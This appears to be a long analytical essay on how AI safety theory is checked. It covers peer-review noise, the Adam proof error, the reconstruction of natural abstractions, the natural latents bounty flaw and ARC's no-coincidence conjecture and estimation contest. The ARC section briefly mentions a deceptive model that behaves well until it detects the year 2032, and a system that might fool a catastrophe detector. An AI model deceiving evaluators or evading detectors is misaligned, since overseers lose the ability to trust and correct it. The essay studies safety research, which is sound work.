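Turner's first power-seeking theorem was reviewed at the 2021 conference. When two committees reviewed the same paper that year, a paper accepted by one had, on average, a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% if the first committee rejected it or its authors withdrew it. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but a funder who treated a rejected safety theorem as worthless would often be wrong. These averages cover every kind of submission, and committees may agree more or less often about theorems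 than about experiments.

Few of the disagreements seem to have been about serious errors. NeurIPS normally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the paper had a fatal flaw. In 2021 it rejected four papers for fatal flaws although one committee had accepted them, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. That is six papers, compared with 203 split decisions. Most of the other disagreements were presumably about how interesting, new or well presented the work was. The experiment could not detect any errors that both committees missed.

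Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in the reviewers' scores. After correcting for differences in reviewers' strictness, they found that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also looked up citations seven years later and found that higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers that they could trace, but not among the accepted papers. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of impact and an even worse measure of relevance to safety, but the result suggests that conference review works better as a filter than as a ranking.

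More agreement would not necessarily have meant better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees chose the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They add that some disagreement may help, because it stops reviewers from consistently rejecting one type of paper. This could benefit an unfamiliar kind of safety research, since researchers can resubmit a rejected paper and may get more sympathetic reviewers.

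There is little sign that reviewing has since become more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in decisions at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. It simulates a second committee using a statistical model of how review scores lead to decisions. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation produces a disagreement rate very close to the 23% that NeurIPS observed in 2021. A simulation is weaker evidence than a real second committee, because it includes only the kinds of disagreement built into it.

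### The faulty proof behind Adam

Published proofs can be wrong even on popular subjects with many experts. In 2015, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks, at ICLR, along with a proof that it converges, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identified a false assumption in the proof and gave a simple example in which Adam moves towards the worst possible answer.

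Training algorithms like Adam adjust a number by moving it against the slope of the loss. Adam also divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes, so steps become relatively larger when recent slopes have been small. The proof wrongly assumed that this scaling could never make the steps relatively larger than before. They can grow after a large slope because Adam gradually gives older slopes less weight.

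In the example, the algorithm has to choose a number x between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x in every third round and −x in the other two. Over three rounds the losses add up to x, so the best choice is −1. Apart from a common factor that sets the overall size of the steps, an algorithm that simply followed the slopes would move down by 3 and then up by 1 twice, so it would reach −1. With the settings that Reddi and colleagues chose, Adam shrinks the large step to about 1.05. In the next two rounds the effect of the large slope has mostly faded, and Adam takes steps of about 0.76 and 0.97 in the other direction. It therefore moves up by about 0.68 every three rounds and ends up at +1.

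Their fix is to divide by the largest typical slope seen so far. The two upward steps then shrink to about 0.35 each, so together they are smaller than the downward step, and the algorithm moves towards −1. ICLR published the correction in 2018, three years after the original paper, and gave it a Best Paper Award.

Researchers are still working out how much the example matters. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings of a common kind, there is a problem on which Adam fails. An engineer starts with the problem and can adjust the settings to suit it. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) defends the original algorithm, which need not contradict the correction if the settings may depend on the problem. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) returned to the question a few months later.

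The faulty proof did limited harm because engineers had already used Adam successfully in several applications and did not need the theorem to know that it often worked. A theorem about controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet has no such practical record. If its proof contained a similar mistake, people might rely on the result for years before anything went visibly wrong.

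## Outside researchers reconstruct the natural abstractions theory

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, developed his theory of "natural abstractions" over several years of forum posts, not in a paper with the stated definitions and proofs that a conference referee needs. Readers of the posts could easily mistake a conjecture or an intuition for a theorem. In 2023, three other researchers worked out what he was claiming, wrote full proofs of two of his theorems, and published a list of what was missing.

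### Why temperature matters across the room

Wentworth wants to know whether different minds will end up using the same concepts. In a sealed box of gas, each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where a molecule is, so an observer soon can't use its exact position to predict anything useful about the rest of the box. The total energy does not change, so the temperature remains useful for predicting the gas later and at the far end of the box. According to *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, even a superintelligence could do no better in practice than a human scientist. It would measure the energy and any other conserved quantities, and treat everything else as random.

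Wentworth hypothesizes that, in much of the world, a few summaries capture most of how distant things affect each other, and that most learners settle on similar summaries because they need to predict similar things. If AI systems share human concepts, people will find it easier to interpret what a system represents and to direct it towards things they care about.

*The Telephone Theorem* compares the world to the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message has two parts, each a yes or a no. Everyone passes on the first part perfectly but flips the second 10% of the time. The second part is right 90% of the time after one whisper, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty, which is hardly better than guessing. The first part is like the energy of the gas, and the second is like the position of a molecule.

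In symbols, let X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … be a Markov chain, like the line of whisperers. Let f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t), the probabilities that someone who sees only X_t should give to the possible values of X₀. The theorem has two parts:

1. P(X₀ | X_t) = P(X₀ | f_t(X_t)), so f_t(X_t) keeps everything that X_t reveals about X₀.
2. As t grows, f_t(X_t) converges in probability to some random variable f_∞.

The first part is true almost by definition. The second holds because the information that X_t carries about X₀ can only shrink and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, another step hardly changes the best prediction. In the example, f_t(X_t) still gives the first part of the message with certainty, while its prediction for the second part approaches 50–50.

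### Separating nine claims

The three outsiders, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, published *Natural Abstractions* on LessWrong in 2023. Jenner wrote most of the review and worked out how to divide up the claims. Lang wrote most of the mathematics, as part of a training programme for alignment researchers. Chan proved the Telephone theorem and surveyed related work. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and also showed him a draft.

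The researchers distinguished two hypotheses that people often confused. The Universality Hypothesis is that many learners settle on similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that these abstractions depend on information repeated across many parts of a system. For example, the atoms in any small patch of a spinning gear reveal how fast the gear is turning, but no distant patch reveals how one particular atom is moving. AI systems might share human concepts even if redundancy is the wrong way to define those concepts.

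Jenner and colleagues then split the theory into nine narrower claims, some of which earlier summaries had seldom mentioned. One is that natural abstractions are separate from one another. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so are mixtures of the two, such as speed multiplied by temperature. If learners could choose any such mixture, two of them might never choose the same one. Wentworth's definitions pick out all the redundant information together, without singling out speed or temperature.

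### Faults in the proofs

Wentworth had already sketched proofs of the Telephone theorem and of a second theorem, which generalises one by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. The second theorem concerns large systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a few numbers summarise all the information such a system contains about its parameters, most of its variables follow a mathematically convenient type of distribution called an exponential family. The reviewers turned both sketches into formal proofs, apart from some technical conditions in the second.

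They could not do the same for the claims about redundant information, which had only rough sketches or intuitive arguments. Wentworth told them that one of these sketches was incorrect. He had also hoped to use the second theorem to show that natural abstractions leave only simple distributions behind, but he now said that his proof was wrong and the statement was 80% likely to be false. The reviewers got him to disclose these errors, which they had not found themselves, and put them where other readers would see them.

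They also found that Wentworth had claimed more for the Telephone theorem than it proves. He had called it "basically proven" that a low-dimensional summary captures what matters far away, but the theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If everyone in the line passes on a thousand-page book perfectly, the theorem still holds and the summary is the whole book.

Wentworth had also written that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the review's appendix, explains why this is misleading. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no answer down a line, and the first errs 10% of the time, the second 1%, the third 0.1% and so on. Nobody is perfectly reliable, but the last person in even a very long line would still be right about 89% of the time, so about half of the original information survives.

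Wentworth replied that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" about low-dimensional summaries and that the claim was arguably not true in general.

### Faults in the definitions

The most serious problem with the definitions is that they depend on how one describes a system. Suppose one coin toss places the centre of a pair of particles at +10 or −10, and another decides which particle is one unit to the right of the centre and which is one unit to the left. If the first particle is at 11, the second must be at 9. Each position determines the other, so all the information is redundant. But physicists can also describe the pair by its centre and the distance and direction from one particle to the other. These come from separate coin tosses, so each gives no information about the other. Under this description nothing is redundant, and the supposed natural abstractions disappear even though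 the system is the same.

Wentworth answered that physics strongly favours some descriptions, because things mostly interact with their neighbours, and nobody has reason to combine the states of five distant patches of space. This rules out many odd descriptions. One reviewer replied that the centre of mass of many particles also combines distant things, yet it seems perfectly reasonable.

The definitions also leave out how a learner stores information. A message encrypted with a good cipher keeps all its information, but no one can feasibly read it without the key. By Wentworth's measure, a system that stored the encrypted message would have the same abstraction as one that stored the plain text, but people trying to read an AI system's concepts would learn nothing from the encrypted version. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had been his main project for the past month.

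He also agreed that his theorems concerned infinite distances, while useful concepts apply at finite ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. He later admitted that the finite case had "turned out to be more difficult than I expected".

### Faults in the case for relevance

Wentworth had begun the theory to test whether AI systems learn human concepts. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that more than three years later, he had not published any major experiments, while researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on the question. They accepted that a theory of human values might need a theory of abstraction, since people value things like apples and music rather than arrangements of particles. But they doubted that the theory of abstraction had to come first. Measure theory underlies probability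 theory, for example, yet people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth also hoped to find better definitions of ideas such as agency, but Jenner and colleagues thought these ideas might be more like mathematical concepts than the physical concepts, such as trees, that the theory was designed for.

Wentworth replied that the importance of abstraction should not yet be clear to outsiders. He said people would first have to try agent foundations problems themselves, fail, and repeatedly find that they needed an understanding of abstraction. He may be right, but this leaves a funder in the position Nguyen describes, where only someone who already has the expertise can tell whether it is worth having.

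The reviewers and Wentworth disagreed most about precision. The reviewers argued that a single counterexample can refute a precise claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim has to refute every reading of it. Wentworth thought that academics formalise too early in order to make their work easier to defend, and that polishing the wrong definitions wastes time. In one post, he had written that he was "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but nobody did so for about 18 months after he posted the two main theorems.

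### A theory that a referee could check

Wentworth and David Lorell then rebuilt the theory around "natural latents". A latent is a variable that someone doesn't observe directly but uses to explain observations, as temperature explains why two thermometers agree. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes the ability to handle approximations as a major piece missing from the earlier theory.

Let X and Y be two observations and Λ a latent. I(A; B | C) is the amount of information, in bits, that A gives about B to someone who already knows C. Λ is a natural latent, with an error of at most ε, if it meets three conditions:

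- I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε. Once you know Λ, X tells you almost nothing more about Y.
- I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε. Once you know X, Y tells you almost nothing more about Λ.
- I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

These conditions do not need an infinite chain. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different latents. They claim that if the first agent's latent is natural, the agent can always express it in terms of the second's, and that no more general condition guarantees this without further assumptions. A probability specialist could referee this claim without reading years of forum posts.

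Some of the 2023 objections remain. The theorem assumes the agents already make the same predictions about the same X and Y, so it does not show that they would divide up the world the same way. The September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* also says that translation is possible only "in principle", because the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### The bounty and the flaw

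A natural latent may include irrelevant randomness. If you add a coin toss to the temperature, the result still meets all three conditions, because the toss is unrelated to both thermometer readings. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents stochastic. They prefer "deterministic" latents, which you can determine almost completely from either observation alone, because these give cleaner guarantees about translation. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose error is larger by at most a constant factor.

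In April 2025 they offered a prize in *$500 Bounty Problem* for a proof. They closed the bounty that August with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and said they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. Readers congratulated them, and one called the result a meaningful step forward after a long stretch of minor ones.

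Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty. When it closed, they decided to work through the published proof to gain experience and perhaps improve its bound. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. One step in the proof was supposed to increase the error by only a small multiple. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples until the counterexamples showed that the increase could be unlimited.

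This is good evidence for the reviewers' position on precision. Harwood and Gillen could refute the proof because Wentworth and Lorell had written it as a series of definite steps. The readers' congratulations were weak evidence that the proof was correct.

Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, based on a numerical search. The hardest cases they found resemble a pair of fair coins that agree 89% of the time. A deterministic latent can ignore both coins, which leaves their connection unexplained, or copy one coin, which cannot be fully determined from the other. Either way, the three errors add up to 0.5 bits. A random label can reduce the total to about 0.275 bits. When the coins agree, the label matches their shared face with 95% probability and is the other face with 5% probability. When they disagree, it is either face with equal probability. The deterministic latent's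 total error is 1.82 times as large, the largest reliable gap they found.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with AI systems and checked with the proof assistant Lean. It limited the factor to 1,771, compared with 9 in the invalid proof. Contributors soon lowered this limit to 96, and one of them reported a case in which the factor is at least 1.948. For months the conjecture had misled the researchers who proposed it, but it now appears to be a theorem. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose.

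### Experiments on trained networks

Wentworth ran some early experiments but did not write them up, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results mean. He and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, but this "basically did not work". A related calculation inside an image-generating neural network worked "quite well".

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* proposes a test on pictures of handwritten digits. A program would repeatedly redraw a picture of a six, one pixel at a time, basing each pixel on all the other pixels. If the theory is right, accidental details should disappear, but the picture should remain a six in roughly the same handwriting. The reviewers warned that the proposal had several serious problems and that others should treat it only as a starting point.

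Jenner and colleagues report that existing experiments on neural networks have mixed results. Researchers can often match the internal representations of separately trained image networks. But in 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the same design sometimes learned different representations of a small mathematical task, even when trained on the data in the same order. These experiments test whether networks converge on similar representations, but they don't test whether redundancy is the cause.

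Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that simplified networks of one type, trained in the usual way, all learn the same representation up to a rotation, even when their sizes and training data differ. A rotation is easy to undo, so the cipher problem would not arise. But these networks are linear, unlike those that companies use, and the proof suggests at least six ways the agreement could fail.

A later critic asked what Wentworth's supporters would accept as strong evidence against the hypothesis, since examples of learners that use different abstractions had apparently not been enough. More experiments may do little to resolve the disagreement until the supporters say what result would count.

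### What a reconstruction costs and who pays

Jenner and colleagues did not report their hours. If each of them spent one to two months on the project, which is only a guess, it took roughly 500 to 1,000 hours in total. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper puts in perhaps one or two per cent of that time. The project also required knowledge of measure-theoretic probability and of the research on neural network representations, and the patience to read years of posts.

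A referee can still be the better choice for a single proof. Reviewer A found the gaps in Lemma 7 of *Asymptotic Convergence* with an ordinary report, and Harwood and Gillen needed only about 20 hours to find theirs. But a referee asked to review Wentworth's posts in 2023 would probably have sent them back as too informal, and nobody would have learned which parts were sound. The reconstruction gave other people two proofs to check, a survey of related work, and a list of claims to challenge one at a time. One reader wrote that they finally had something to share that would make people understand the theory.

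The reviewers were less independent than anonymous referees because they relied on Wentworth to tell them whether they had understood him, but they still criticized his work. Another researcher, who had studied Wentworth's work the year before, posted a much shorter review that same month, calling his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" and recommending the reconstruction as the better assessment. The two reviews had similar conclusions, but a reader who disagreed could more easily check the reasons in the longer one.

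Most of the money for this kind of checking has so far come from funds for training and research. Lang worked on the review as part of his training programme, and ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Harwood's part of the work on the flawed proof. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique from 2024, grew out of a conversation among fellows whose fellowship was funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. This arrangement is sensible because trying to rebuild a theory is a good way to learn it. But trainees choose what interests them, which may not be what a funder most needs checked. The $500 bounty also rewarded a proof rather than finding a mistake in one.

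Whoever already funds the research is the natural candidate to pay for a reconstruction. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. If there are five, a reconstruction that takes one person three to six months would take 5% to 10% as much labor as the topic receives in a year. That seems reasonable before a funder renews a large grant or many newcomers join the field.

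This kind of reconstruction is harder to justify for a theory that people are about to lose interest in. One of the three reviewers later doubted that the project had been very useful, because fewer people were discussing natural abstractions by then. The reviewer still thought the decision was reasonable at the time, but would now concentrate on a few important points instead of covering everything. A funder with less money would probably do best to start with the theorem that the most later work depends on.

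## The Alignment Research Center states conjectures that others can attack

Jenner and colleagues had to work out what Wentworth was claiming before they could criticise it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has tried to spare outsiders that work. It has published a conjecture that a complexity theorist can attack without reading anything else by ARC, and since 2025 it has measured its methods against a numerical standard. Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy about MIRI in 2016, is a senior author of ARC's main 2026 paper.

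### Arguments weaker than proofs

ARC wants explanations of neural network behavior that a computer can use, even if no person can understand them. The explanations do not have to be proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, introduced the idea of a heuristic estimator. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* describes this as a fast program that turns arguments about an unknown quantity into a best guess at its value.

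For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 if the bits x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the bits x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Both bits in each pair are 1 a quarter of the time. If you presume that the pairs are independent, you estimate that the circuit outputs 1 in one case out of 16. Someone then points out that both pairs contain x₂, so only three bits need to be 1, and you raise the estimate to one in eight. Unlike an answer settled by proof, a heuristic estimate can change whenever somebody notices another connection.

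### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's conjecture comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposes that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of pi. Nobody has proved this, but they see no reason for any other proportion. If 3s turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation.

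The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so two different inputs never give the same output. ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023.

Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

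- for every C that has the property, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

With n = 1, the circuit shuffles the eight three-bit strings. Four of them end in 0, and the property requires all four to go to strings ending in 1. A random shuffle does this one time in 70. With n = 2, the probability is about one in 217. ARC's general estimate, e^(−2ⁿ), is crude for tiny circuits but shows how quickly the probability falls. With n = 10, it is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

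Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The advice π could be the statement "this circuit flips every bit", and V could confirm it by checking the gates. Without advice, V might have to try all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, which is about 10⁶⁰ inputs when n = 100.

Once circuits are moderately large, there are too few of them for any to be likely to have the property by luck, which favours the conjecture. Hilton, who leads research at ARC, uses this kind of counting to answer the objection that a few cases must arise by luck. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck. With n = 20, ARC's random circuits have 400 layers of 20 gates, and fewer than 250,000 bits are enough to describe one. There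 are therefore fewer than 2²⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, while the chance that a random shuffle has the property is about one in 2¹'⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so we should not expect even one circuit to have it by luck. This assumes that random circuits behave like random shuffles, which is itself a conjecture.

V resembles a proof assistant that also accepts strong evidence, so it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. About 37% of such circuits have the property by chance. V must accept all of these, and since it probably cannot distinguish them from the circuits that lack the property, it will accept those too. The conjecture allows these errors because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

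### What a complexity theorist can do with it

The conjecture is a weaker version of NP = coNP, a famous unproven claim. Roughly, the claim is that whenever no input makes a circuit do some particular thing, there is a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists think the claim is false. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, rather than 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

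ARC's argument for this connection is short enough to check here. Given any circuit that outputs 0 or 1, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged, and it flips every bit of z unless the original circuit outputs 1 on x. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when the original circuit outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has the property only if the original never outputs 1, which is called being "unsatisfiable". ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, and a student could find and fix it in a few minutes without having any opinion about AI.

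Two earlier versions show how an outsider might break the conjecture. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This failed because V could try a few random inputs without needing an explanation. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit almost always output the same bit, so the coincidence is not surprising. In the second version, the coincidence was that a circuit turning 2n bits into n bits never outputs all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer worked, but the random circuits were still too predictable. ARC chose reversible circuits to avoid both problems, and says it would revise the conjecture again if someone found another trick.

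ARC also says that a genuine refutation might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a different research direction. In 2017, a commenter under Dewey's post asked for theory papers to propose experiments that could disprove them. ARC has done something close to this, although its test is mathematical.

The conjecture is easier to attack than to confirm. ARC expects that if it is true, mathematicians probably cannot prove it from the standard axioms, because they could not rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Refuting it would also take more than one strange circuit, since V could have that circuit built in. Neyman points out that a critic could instead show that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying that circuit.

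### Responses from outside ARC

De Bona, a computer scientist who left an assistant professorship for independent research, asked whether the 99% should refer only to circuits that lack the property. Hilton replied that this wording was slightly more natural, and that the two versions are equivalent if hardly any random circuits have the property. De Bona then proved in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, given one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, critics can therefore refute the original by refuting any of the stronger versions.

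Other responses are more tentative. In *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes on earlier versions of the principle, an outsider guesses that it is true of many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but false in general. Neyman reports that when ARC tried one commenter's way of generating small circuits with the property, they could immediately see why the circuits had it. This is weak support for the conjecture, because small circuits have little room for a hidden reason. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of ARC's agenda, lists a paper by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

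These exchanges needed little shared background. De Bona first asked about one phrase in the statement, and Hilton could answer in a paragraph.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while before publishing it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more practical target, estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs.

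Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

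ARC calls its target the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimator that receives the network's weights, an explanation π that is not much longer than the weights, a question c about the network, and a tolerance ε. It must meet three conditions:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random questions c, is no larger than the error from sampling that many inputs.
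3. It is "mechanistic".

If ε is 0.01, the estimator can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and its estimate has to be as accurate as their average. The question is random because the explanation π could contain the answer if there were only one question.

ARC has not formally defined the third condition, which is that the estimator should deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose there is a simple argument that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred known inputs and answer 100/2ⁿ, until somebody explained why the others behave the same way. This example is clear, but in harder cases outsiders would have to rely on ARC's judgment of what counts as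 mechanistic, whereas they can check the other two conditions by timing and calculation.

### An estimate without running the network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the target for one kind of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training.

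A neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated without sampling. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or exactly bell-shaped in distribution. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, which are averages, covariances and higher-order measures of how a distribution departs from a bell curve, and update them layer by layer. If they track cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, so with K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth.

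They prove that for networks of fixed depth, their best method reaches a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial functions rather than ReLU, so they tested ReLU networks separately. At width 256, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

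The results on rare events matter more for safety. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing the event. However, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because the Alignment Research Center counted arithmetic operations rather than running time and made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

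### A public contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to do better using any method, including sampling. ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, counting any share below half as half. An entry with a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that used 60% of its budget would score 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Lower scores are better, so a judge can rank a program without understanding it. For the prizes, the organisers rerun the final entries on networks that nobody has seen, so an entrant cannot win by tuning a program to the public examples.

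In Phase 1, which opened in June, the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with help from a language model, gives public scores for several entries. The score for plain sampling comes from another participant's write-up, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026).

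| Method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 6.47 |
| Carefully spaced inputs (Kellen Heraty) | 0.97 |
| Carefully spaced inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Mechanistic method only (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

The leading documented entries still ran the network on many inputs, but chose the inputs much better than random selection would. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. This result went against ARC's expectation, and an outsider could see that without understanding cumulants. It does not contradict ARC's theorem, which concerns wide networks of fixed depth, or its prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm rather than the best one people would find in a few weeks.

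For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This is sensible if the aim is to improve those methods, but it makes Phase 2 a less neutral test of ARC's prediction. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an August entry, combined mechanistic and sampling estimates in a 3:1 ratio and did better than either alone. The deadline for entries is 17 October 2026.

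The contest also produced mathematics that ARC had not asked for. According to jamesrahenry, Heraty proved that no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs, with nonnegative weights, could improve on his set by more than about 0.02% on a theoretical measure of error. Team Puffi's mechanistic method did worse than sampling, but its error was 77% lower than that of one of ARC's own methods. The survey also found that two teams disagreed about how much one extra group of inputs helps, with one measuring about 19% and the other about 0.9%. Both teams have the data to find out why.

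Scores are reliable only if the program that calculates them is, and ARC had warned that entrants could hack the software that counts arithmetic operations. Near the end of Phase 1, two entries had scores far better than any published technique could explain. A final rescoring removed them from the public leaderboard, apparently without a public explanation. Phase 2 has stricter rules about what code may run.

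Cash prizes for scores also discourage people from sharing methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all undocumented. An undocumented program can show that a better score is possible, but other researchers cannot build on it. ARC therefore set aside $20,000 for the submission that most advances its research, judged partly on a written explanation.

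### From random circuits to trained AI systems

Proving the no-coincidence conjecture would by itself reveal little about whether an AI system is safe. The conjecture guarantees that an explanation exists, but finding it might take longer than the age of the universe. The verifier V might also rely on advice with no natural meaning. ARC says unsatisfying reasons like these are more likely to make the conjecture true than false, so refuting it would probably be more informative than proving it.

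A refutation would show that some circuits have the property without any short explanation that an efficient checker could use, but engineers might never build anything like those circuits. ARC has a second version of the matching sampling principle for neural networks, whose weights come from training. In this version, another program monitors the training and builds up the explanation as it goes, in about the same time as the training itself. This could work for every network that people train even if the conjecture about circuits is false. ARC's statement that it might change direction therefore reflects its own reasoning, and other researchers could react differently.

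The contest is also far from testing a real system. Its networks are untrained, and Wu and colleagues ignore high-order patterns that training can make important. Their method needs a formula for the inputs, but developers usually have only examples. Estimating how often a detector reports a catastrophe helps only if the system cannot fool the detector. ARC hopes to deal with that problem by flagging cases where the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason, but the contest does not test that approach.

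A funder who doubts that ARC can get from random networks to trained ones can look for evidence now in work on *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC says nobody is close to fully understanding these models. It counts a mechanistic estimate of a model's error as an explanation of the model. If ARC or anyone else could consistently beat sampling with such estimates on these models, that would be better evidence for the agenda than a higher score on a random network with 16.8 million parameters. If years of effort failed on models this small, few people should expect the approach to work on a large one.

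## Peer review built for alignment theory

The Alignment Research Center's contest can rank programs by their scores, but judging most alignment theory requires someone to read it. Since 2018, much of that reading has happened on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site run alongside LessWrong. In 2026, after several smaller experiments, a group of researchers began setting up a journal for the field.

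### What comments and votes miss

According to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the Alignment Forum's founders wanted a place where the field's top researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn to contribute. An author can post an idea and get objections the same day, often from the people who care most about the topic. The founders restricted membership, which helps keep the comments worth reading. One user warned that a system so reliant on trust could look like an "old boys' club".

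Readers give some posts far more attention than others. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi (2021) asked which posts deserved a thorough review. One author suggested a post on which he had never received feedback. Another had explained why quantum computing would not help with alignment, but readers had since asked him why he thought it would. A third believed he had refuted an argument that people still cited with approval, and he wanted someone else to decide who was right.

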